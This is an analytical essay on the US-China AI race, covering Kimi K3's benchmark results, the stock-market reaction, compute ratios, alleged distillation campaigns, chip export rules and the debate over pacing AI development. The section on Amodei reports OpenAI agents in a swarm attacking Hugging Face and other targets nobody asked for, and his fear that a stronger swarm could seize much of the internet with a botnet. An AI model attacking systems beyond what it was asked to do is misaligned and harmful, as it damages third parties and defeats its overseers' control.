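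Differences in how the tests handled American safeguards explain part of the contrast. In several of the tests that Moonshot AI reported, the older Opus 4.8 answered whenever Fable 5 refused a request. K3 beat Fable by 42 to 35 on SWE-Marathon, a set of long programming tasks, but Opus was used on 35% of the tasks. Moonshot acknowledges that this may have lowered Fable's score. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The institutes' results are therefore closer to the full capabilities of the models American developers have built, while Moonshot's are closer to what a paying customer would get.

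Distillation might also explain why K3 was good at coding and weak at hacking. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on Claude's answers, which would contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic blocks such requests. But safeguards against hacking don't block mathematics, so this cannot explain the FrontierMath score. A general weakness in long, difficult reasoning would explain both the FrontierMath score and the weakness at hacking. One security tester quoted in thezvi's *On Kimi K3* leaned towards that explanation after K3 did worse than Grok 4.5 on most of his team's benchmarks.

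### The first verdicts

Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) appeared on the day of the announcement. It warned that K3 had been available for only hours and that early benchmarks might overstate its reliability in real work. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* declared that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". It cited Arena's rankings for front-end coding and text, and K3's price, which was 40% below Opus 4.8's.

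That conclusion went further than China's own claims. Moonshot had said K3 trailed two American models, and the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) called K3 "close to" the leading closed models.

The blogger thezvi thought Axios was wrong and put K3 at least four months behind, most likely six. He pointed to an unofficial early score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which placed K3 exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. He argued that much of its improvement was to be expected from a model of that size. He also quoted Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who estimated that K3's pretraining was about eight months behind. On this account, post-training, helped by distillation, had closed part of the gap.

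Both sides were working from little evidence. thezvi said that few people had been able to try K3 and that he was less certain than usual. But the choice of index mattered more than the shortage of data. scaling01 applied the same method to two indexes within days of the release:

| Index | Time since American models had K3's score | Lag between the trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
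| Epoch Capabilities Index (preliminary score of 155.5) | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

Estimates of how far K3 was behind thus ranged from five weeks to six months. Epoch's September score for K3 was nearly two points higher than its preliminary score, which reduces the trend-line lag to about five months. For general capability, thezvi's six-month estimate was therefore much closer than Axios' headline, though probably a little too long. Axios had better grounds for saying that K3 could compete with American models for ordinary coding work.

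### The stock market

American technology shares fell after the announcement. According to thezvi, Google lost 4.4% and Nvidia more than 2% on the first day. Many people remembered January 2025, when Nvidia's shares collapsed after DeepSeek released R1.

In October, Taboga (2026), an economist at Italy's central bank, compared the two episodes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*. He used market commentary to choose a short period around each release, then calculated how much prices changed from the close on the period's first day to the close on its last.

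| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no figure | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | no figure | −35.1% |

The American market fell by almost the same amount after R1 and K3, but the biggest losers were different. Taboga attributes the difference to price. R1 cost $2.19 per million tokens of output when OpenAI's o1-preview cost $60, so investors wondered whether AI companies would need as many chips as they had planned to buy. K3 cost $15 when GPT-5.6 Sol cost $30, but it used so many tokens that running the whole Artificial Analysis index on it cost only 29% less than on Sol. K3 therefore gave investors little reason to expect lower demand for chips, though it did give customers another supplier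 at roughly the existing price.

Z.ai and MiniMax had the most to lose from that because they sold models and had few other businesses. Alibaba and Tencent also develop models, but they have other large businesses, and their shares barely moved.

These price changes do not show how much of the falls K3 caused. Taboga uses the raw changes, whereas event studies often subtract the return that a share would have earned anyway, based on how it usually moves with the market. Both periods were during an earnings season. In July 2026, investors were also reassessing semiconductor companies, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. The R1 period covers one trading day, while the K3 period covers two. Taboga warns that the falls are not even an upper limit on the effect of either release, since other news may have pushed prices up.

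Z.ai's shares fell by 35%, more than the general market decline can explain, so Taboga's account of the fall is plausible. The fall is weak evidence that investors thought China had overtaken the United States. Futures linked to Anthropic fell by 1.8% and those linked to OpenAI by 5.0%, although these were thinly traded contracts on cryptocurrency exchanges. Share prices also reflect expected profits, and a company can lose customers to a model that is cheaper or easier to adapt, even if that model is months behind.

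### From third place to ninth

K3 lost third place on the Artificial Analysis index within days, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which went straight to first place. Moonshot's technical report, published with the weights on 27 July, already put K3 fourth, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. By mid-September, newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had pushed it down to ninth, according to The Korea Times.

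K3 hadn't become any worse, but its original rank had depended heavily on its release date, because it was the last of four major launches in eight days. With the same score of 57, it would have been second at the start of July, before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, and fourth at the end of the month. Scores at the top of the index were also close, with K3 three points behind first place and one point ahead of Opus 4.8 in fourth.

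Kimi K3's score fell when Artificial Analysis revised its index. The firm's *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* lists K3 at 44 and Sol at 47, down from 57 and 59 in July. The July version included GPQA-Diamond, which is not among the ten evaluations listed in the firm's *All Releases*.

Some early ratings also changed within a week. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, Fable 5's lead over K3 fell from 92 points at launch to 61 on 23 July, though neither developer had announced a new version.

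A first-week ranking can show that a Chinese company has released a model about as good as recent American ones at the tasks tested. For K3, those tasks included web design and much office work, and its later fall to ninth place doesn't change that result. But a rank shows only how many models are ahead, not by how many months, and it leaves out abilities that nobody has tested yet. UK AISI and CAISI did not publish their hacking results until 23 July, a week after the announcement and well after the boldest headlines.

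A ranking of public models also leaves out Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been available to selected users since April. By scaling01's estimate, it would score about 161 on Epoch's index, almost four points above K3's September score. That gap is about three months of progress at the American rate.

A ranking also reflects a model at one moment, and its developer may still be able to improve it. Moonshot later released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with further post-training. K3.1 Pro has the same 2.8 trillion parameters as K3 but scored 3.5 points higher on *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial certification exams.

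## What keeps Chinese models close and what holds them back

Chinese developers have much less compute than American ones, which slows them down, but they also benefit from coming second. The measured lag of six to seven months reflects both effects. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the American compute advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese developers close about half of that gap through distillation.

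### Sixteen times the compute

According to IFP, the leading American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the leading Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Converting that ratio into months requires a growth rate. A model's capability depends on effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If effective compute at the frontier grows by the same factor every year, a developer with less compute is behind by

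lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

A ratio of 16 and a lag of 13 months imply that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year (16 to the power 12/13). Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, and that better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, these estimates give 12- to 15-fold growth a year, which supports the 13-fold figure. If progress has sped up since then, the same ratio corresponds to a shorter lag.

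The growth rate should include algorithmic progress only if Chinese developers have algorithms as good as the Americans' at the same date. If they instead got each improvement only when they reached the capability level at which American developers had found it, better algorithms would save them no time, and the lag would depend only on the growth of physical compute. With physical compute growing 4.5-fold a year, a 16-fold difference in compute would mean a lag of 22 months.

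IFP's figure of 13 months therefore seems to depend on research ideas reaching China quickly, which they probably do. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how ideas spread when researchers gossip, change jobs or work out a rival's method from public information. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Knowing that something is possible also encourages other companies to put effort into it, as several did after OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

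The blogger Scott Alexander thinks compute matters more. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he estimates that a tenfold compute advantage gives a lead of one to two years. At that rate, the 16-fold advantage cited by IFP would give a lead of 14 to 29 months.

Estimates of the ratio also vary. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the US share of the world's high-end AI compute at 74% and China's at 14%. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper calling for stricter export controls, cites a study that projects a ratio of about 11 if the United States tightens its restrictions. The table converts these ratios at both growth rates, along with the two training runs that Luong compared.

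| What the ratio compares | Estimate from | Ratio | Lag if Chinese developers get new algorithms at once | Lag if algorithms arrive late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-end compute in each country | Federal Reserve, via Just Security | 5.3 | 8 months | 13 months |
| All AI compute in each country | Astral Codex Ten | 10 | 11 months | 18 months |
| Compute available to each country under tighter controls | study cited by Anthropic | 11 | 11 months | 19 months |
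| Compute of the leading developers | IFP, via ChinaTalk | 16 | 13 months | 22 months |
| Training runs of Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max | Luong | 33 | 16 months | 28 months |

The 13-month figure could easily be off by several months in either direction. But every lag in the table is longer than the six to seven months that evaluators measure, so Chinese developers must be making up time in some other way.

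A company with few chips can still put most of them into one important training run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) cites this as one reason China kept producing competitive models under export controls, which affect the whole industry more than any single run. The company then has too few chips left for other work, such as running experiments and serving customers. Moonshot users complained in 2025 that Kimi K2 was too slow, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid similar trouble, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*.

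### Where Chinese developers get their chips

China makes few of the chips its developers need. Anthropic cites a forecast, based on company plans, that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. AI chips also need very fast memory, and China can't make enough of it. 80,000 Hours says Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of this year's AI chips and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest.

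*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, July 2025) found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on several technical measures. A large gap remains. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT at 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin, which also moves data to and from memory about five times as fast.

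Chinese developers depend on American chips, which 80,000 Hours expects to provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power at the end of 2027. They can buy some legally. In January 2026, the United States approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it to protect Chinese chipmakers. Chinese companies have also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year, which are normally used for gaming and design and fall just under the limits in the export rules.

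An unknown number of AI chips also reach China through smuggling. According to Anthropic, US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. But enforcement can work. When Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

Renting has been the largest channel for Chinese companies to get access to restricted chips. Export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, so the companies could rent chips abroad that Nvidia couldn't sell them in China. ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway, and Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle, but most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training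 data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

The US Commerce Department moved to restrict this channel on 16 November 2026. Its new rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will give a China-based company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres share one limit and that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

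A cluster of 750 H100 chips is too small to train a flagship model. An H100 can perform nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. At this speed, 750 chips would need about 19 months to perform the 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations that Luong attributes to Qwen3-Max, and most developers would consider the model obsolete by then.

Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says that officials will decide licence applications under the rule case by case, so its effect will depend on how many they approve. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use. To further curb smuggling, it requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts US-based recipients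 that report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Before the rule appeared, Chan told NDTV that controlling rentals would mean monitoring data centres in many countries, and that success would be a matter of degree.

Reuters attributes the delay of Z.ai's next GLM model to reduced access to advanced chips, and Bloomberg reports unused computing capacity in Asia, according to Tom's Hardware. The new rule took effect on 19 November and allowed 90 days for the transition, so it alone can't explain why Z.ai missed a launch planned for November. But parts of the rental market were already under pressure. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, had been under US investigation since 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves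 To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). Any effect of the November rule on released models should appear in 2027, because training for the models on sale in late 2026 began before the rule.

### How much following is worth

Distillation helps a follower with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. This training now takes more than half of American developers' compute, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A follower that records the successful answers can skip many of the failed attempts.

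IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months that Chinese companies lose to their 16-fold disadvantage. 80,000 Hours compares this to giving them four times as many chips. This is the same estimate in different units, because recovering half the lost time is equivalent to reducing the disadvantage by a factor of 4, the square root of 16.

IFP calibrated its estimate partly on experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on the output of R1. One small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model, according to Hindustan Times. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 includes a more useful comparison, because DeepSeek also tested reinforcement learning alone. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 47% on a competition mathematics test with that method, and 72.6% after training on R1's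 answers.

These experiments show that a small model can learn a lot from a much stronger one. They are much weaker evidence about a large model that is only months behind the one it copies, because it has less to learn. DeepSeek was also copying its own model, with full access to its reasoning, while a rival can use only what the American companies let customers see. And answers to mathematics problems are easy to check, unlike much of the work people use AI for. ChinaTalk itself calls the evidence useful but scarce.

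A shortage of compute affects when a developer can finish a model, so 13 months minus 6.5 should equal the development lag. The result, 6.5 months, agrees well with the measured release lag, but the development lag is probably longer. ChinaTalk adds about two months for the time that American companies keep models internal. If the development lag is nearly nine months and compute accounts for 13, following saves only a little over four. If following saves 6.5 months or more, the compute disadvantage must account for more than 15.

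ChinaTalk suspects that following as a whole is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one of its benefits. American companies pay a premium for new training data and reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated workplaces and problem sets used to train models. Suppliers often sell the same material more widely and at much lower prices months later, so a company that waits can spend the savings on something else.

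Other analysts doubt that distillation matters this much. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, a June 2026 blog post, accepts that output from frontier models gives a developer an efficient start on reasoning, but denies that it is the main driver of Chinese progress. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disputes a White House memorandum's claim that distilled models fall short of the originals, citing the hacking abilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. CAISI's later results make that example weaker evidence for a general rule, because GLM-5.2 was well behind Claude Opus 4.8 at building attacks.

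Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. The article puts the current gap at three to six months, so if he is right, distillation narrows it by slightly less than that. His estimate is close enough to IFP's to support a gain of several months, but neither is precise enough to support a figure as exact as 6.5 months.

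### The alleged campaigns

Most of what outsiders know about unauthorised distillation comes from the companies that object to it. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee. MiniMax allegedly accounted for about 13 million of them and concentrated on agentic coding.

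In its September report, Anthropic gave much larger numbers. It said five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, including 151 million collected by Alibaba over three months. It also accused Moonshot of passing nearly 300,000 of its users' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as its own. On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, according to The Korea Times.

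The September total is about 11 times February's, but Anthropic may have become better at detecting the activity. The number of messages also doesn't show how much a model learned, because one long programming task can involve hundreds of them. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of distilling more than anyone else, even though Alibaba has plenty of data from its other businesses. This doesn't fit the argument in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that start-ups resort to distillation because they lack good data, while large technology companies can use data they already have.

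Anthropic has an interest in these claims because it sells the models in question and wants Congress to declare industrial-scale distillation illegal. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents gives the claims some independent support (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times). It found that Chinese companies and universities widely use American models' output to train their own, and that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper. But the documents mostly concern small, specialised models, so they do not confirm the accusations about the leading ones.

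Beijing called the American claims groundless and accused Washington of a "double standard", NDTV reported. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. When US officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but they made no firm commitment.

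Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) also calls distillation a widely accepted technique. That is correct as a general description. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, used distillation to develop its open model Olmo 3, and OpenAI offers customers tools for it, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Anthropic complains specifically that Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to do it without permission.

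American developers have since strengthened their defences against distillation. Anthropic says early results show that distillers collect 90–99% less data. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover a model's hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%. The measures may cost Anthropic about 5–7% of its revenue, or roughly $4 billion to $6 billion a year at Parekh's November estimate. If Anthropic is willing to accept that cost, it probably considers distillation a serious problem.

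Still, Anthropic can count only the collection it detects, and it expects people to find ways around the new safeguards. Even a 90% reduction would leave 18 million messages from a campaign of 180 million, more than the February total. ChinaTalk expects the defences to protect mathematics better than coding, the area Chinese developers appear to have copied most. Tom's Hardware suggests the defences could widen the gap to nine months, but no evaluator has yet measured such a change.

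### Talent, electricity, data and efficiency

People who expect China to catch up often point to its other advantages, the most substantial of which is talent. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at NeurIPS, the field's main conference. But many of them work in the United States, where they made up 35.7% of top researchers in 2025, according to Qian. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions six years later. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and can offer researchers less compute for their experiments. 80,000 Hours notes that more researchers are staying in China than before, but that change will take years to affect the balance.

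China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and cheap power helps it run less efficient chips. But industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and more power would not give developers the advanced chips or memory they lack.

The argument that data favours China rests on its huge online population and a government that treats data as a national resource. Luong describes how Beijing has made data a formal factor of production, alongside labour and capital, and argues that widespread use of Chinese AI produces data that improves later models. Qian replies that Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and that platforms such as WeChat keep their content closed to outsiders. Chinese and American developers therefore start with largely the same, mostly Western, text. Luong's argument is stronger for post-training, where records of people using AI for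 real work are valuable, but China's industry for supplying such specialised data is much less developed than America's.

That leaves efficiency. The best-known evidence for it is DeepSeek's claim to have trained a model for about $6 million. The figure comes from DeepSeek's 2024 technical report on V3, the base model for R1. The company multiplied the 2.8 million hours of chip time in the official training run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that the total excluded earlier research and experiments. The total also leaves out salaries, so comparing it with an American company's whole development budget is misleading. Some of the saving was also to be expected. If better algorithms cut the required compute to a third each year, a run that cost $30 million one year would cost about $10 million the next in any country.

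Chinese developers have nevertheless made real advances. Chan credits DeepSeek with a new form of attention that uses less computing power and memory. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model relates different parts of a text. Z.ai has adopted DeepSeek's version, and Moonshot has developed another that handles up to a million tokens at much lower cost.

Export controls may have encouraged this work. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that after the controls of 2022, Chinese research shifted towards methods that save compute. It also found that developers made their own copies of software projects for language models more often around major US policy events. Copying rose by 0.143 per project per week for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The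 study shows a correlation, and Chinese interest in open models was also growing for other reasons.

Greater efficiency would close the gap only if Chinese developers improved faster than American ones, and Moonshot's own figures don't show that. It claims a 2.5-fold gain from K2 to K3 over a year, while Epoch estimated that the whole field gained about threefold a year. Efficiency also gives Chinese companies little lasting advantage when they publish their methods, because American companies can apply the same methods to many more chips. Anthropic adds that finding better algorithms takes compute for experiments. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, but its argument is consistent with that of Epoch's Anson Ho, cited by ChinaTalk, who says companies short of compute have no obvious reason to innovate faster.

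### What Chinese researchers expect

Leading Chinese researchers have been more cautious about China's prospects than many American commentators. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Tang Jie of Z.ai warned that the gap might be widening, even though recent open models made it seem to be narrowing. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that speakers blamed the gap on limited compute and export controls, and estimated American infrastructure to be 10 to 100 times the size of China's.

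Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had become Tencent's chief AI scientist, was much more optimistic than Lin about the same three-to-five-year period. He thought China could realistically catch up in that time, though he named the lack of advanced chipmaking machines as the main technical obstacle.

Chinese companies that want access to American chips have a reason to emphasise the shortage. But they also have to attract investors, and predicting that they will stay behind doesn't usually help. Z.ai and MiniMax had just raised more than $1 billion between them in Hong Kong. Kimi K3 succeeded six months later, but Moonshot itself placed it behind the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so its success did not prove Lin wrong.

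Some Chinese executives think imitating the leaders keeps their companies behind. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it closed the gap between imitation and originality, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. In July 2026, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap with the leaders but would make it difficult to overtake them. The Information reported that the ban was also meant to avoid angering the White House.

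Zhang acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind because it did without distillation. He was defending the ban to his own staff and had every reason to play down its drawbacks, so his admission is better evidence that distillation matters than the same claim from an American company that wants to stop it. However, one company's experience isn't enough to establish how many months distillation saves.

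## The argument that holding back hands China the lead

Written out in full, the argument from Chinese competition against slowing AI development in the United States has four premises:

1. Chinese developers are close behind American ones.
2. They will not hold back if American developers do.
3. Holding back would therefore cost the United States its lead.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the danger of going ahead.

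If all four premises are true, American developers should not hold back. The measured lag of six to seven months supports the claim that Chinese developers are close. The claims about how they would respond to American restraint and how much ground they would gain are predictions. A delay shorter than the lead would reduce it without eliminating it, so a country that is seven months ahead and loses two months is still five months ahead. Premise 4 is a judgement about which outcome is worse, so no benchmark can settle it, and people who invoke China often leave it unstated.

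### Training, internal use and release

The argument is strongest for training. If American companies trained new models more slowly and Chinese companies did not, the gap between the two countries' best models would shrink. The argument also applies to internal use, since a company that kept its own researchers from using a finished model would build the next one more slowly.

The argument is much weaker when applied to releasing a model. A finished model stays just as capable while its developer withholds it, and the company can still use it for research or offer it to the government. Selling access to the model lets Chinese companies record its answers for distillation, and publishing its weights gives them the model itself. Someone whose only worry is Chinese capability therefore has a reason to delay release.

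Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was useful without being on general sale. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic.

The four premises justify a public release only if sales pay for the next training run or wide adoption is itself part of the lead. Anthropic's paper on 2028 makes the second claim. It divides the competition with China into model intelligence, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and each country's stability during the economic change that follows. But it calls intelligence the most important, and a company that withholds a finished model keeps its lead in intelligence.

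### Three sources of pressure

A developer that considers holding back has to think about American rivals, cheap Chinese models and the rivalry between the United States and China, and people often use "China" as shorthand for all three.

American rivals are the most immediate threat to a developer's revenue, and they would create pressure to release models even if China had no AI industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a few American companies racing to win market share and investment. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and the others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, Anthropic would probably gain more than any Chinese company from a six-month delay at OpenAI.

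Anthropic adds to the pressure to release powerful models. The company describes its strategy as a "race to the top", in which it competes at the frontier to show that careful development can succeed commercially. Zvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that other companies then have to match its speed as well as its safety practices.

Cheap Chinese models compete for a different group of customers, those who choose by price or want to run a model on their own computers. Anthropic warns that subsidised, low-cost Chinese AI could spread around the world, and that this could make up for the models being weaker. It also says that businesses still adopt open-weight Chinese models less than the leading closed ones. Lower prices or a good small model would help a developer win back customers who left over price, but releasing a more expensive model a month earlier will not.

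National rivalry is about military power, espionage and scientific progress. A government can compete in these areas without any public release of a model, for instance by using unreleased models itself or restricting chip exports.

| Source of pressure | What a delay might lose | Decisions most affected | What could relieve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American rivals | customers, investors and staff | training and release | one rule for all American developers |
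| Cheap Chinese models | customers who care about price or control | release of small, cheap or open-weight models | lower prices, American open-weight models |
| National rivalry | military, intelligence and research advantages | training and internal use | chip controls, better security, agreement with China |

When a company cites China but is mainly worried about an American competitor, it makes a problem that Congress could solve look like one that requires the Chinese government's cooperation.

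### What officials say

American officials usually make the argument about the country as a whole and apply it to regulation. The White House's AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", sets dominance as its main goal. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* collects other versions. Vice President JD Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, without burdening developers with European-style rules. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that a country behind in AI would also fall behind in its economy, military, science and education.

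Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stated premise 4 openly when he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. Hegseth was ordering the armed forces to put AI into a range of military systems, so his remark was about using AI, not how fast a company should train or release the next model.

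President Trump has used this argument against slowing AI development. In September 2026, he said that the United States was ahead of China and had to stay there because "whoever wins AI wins", according to a Reuters report cited in Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026). He also called fear of AI a "hoax", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express.

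Trump and Bessent treat the lead as all or nothing. Neither remark distinguishes a delay of two weeks from one of two years.

### Amodei's version: slow down within the lead

Trump was responding to Amodei, who had changed his position over the summer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei asked for mandatory outside testing of powerful models and a government power to block their release. He thought tougher measures might become necessary but didn't want to "get ahead of ourselves". By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted companies to slow the growth of capability itself.

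Amodei gave two reasons. Since about the summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

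Pacing, in his sense, does not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would check that they had. He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. They would need the government's help, including an antitrust waiver, because competitors may not normally agree to slow down together.
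- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Amodei accepts that China is close and that too long a delay would let it pull ahead. Unlike Trump, he sees the US lead as time that can be used for safety work.

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, but the measured lead over China is only six to seven months, or nearly nine counting unreleased models. To get that time without losing the lead, he would need to widen it or persuade China to slow down too. His essay favours tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft of models, and action against distillation, according to The Indian Express'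 *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

The New Indian Express sees an unresolved tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The United States could do both by slowing China more than it slows itself, but not by speeding up its own AI research. Qian notes that some proposals for widening the lead include the recursive self-improvement that worries Amodei.

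### Would losing the lead be worse?

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, to count as leading in AI. He also asks how a small advantage in models turns into military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics matter too.

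Anthropic's paper makes the most detailed case for keeping the lead. It says that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI could remove this limit. China's army already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. If a Chinese company had been the first to build a model as capable as Mythos Preview, the Communist Party would have had first access to a tool that finds software flaws and chains them into attacks. The paper also predicts that the country with the best AI will advance faster in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials.

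Only some of these harms depend on who is ahead. A government can automate surveillance of its own citizens with a model that is good enough, even if better ones exist abroad. China was using facial recognition in Xinjiang before it had competitive language models. Hacking is different, because whoever finds a flaw first can use it until someone else fixes it. The case for keeping a lead is therefore stronger for cyberattacks and military research than for repression inside China.

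How long the United States would stay behind also matters. Anthropic says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and if there is none, a country that falls behind can catch up again, as Chinese developers have repeatedly done. But Anthropic also expects AI to help build better AI, so that an advantage in compute grows into a lasting one. In that case, losing the lead temporarily would be much more serious. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States would keep an important advantage even then. With about nine times China's compute, it could run about nine times as many AI workers if the two countries' models were equally good.

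Comparing the two dangers directly, as Hegseth does, leaves out how much holding back would change each of them. Suppose it raises the probability of losing the lead by *a*, and losing the lead would do harm *L*. Suppose it also lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by *b*, and a catastrophe would do harm *C*. Going ahead is then the better choice only if

*a* × *L* > *b* × *C*

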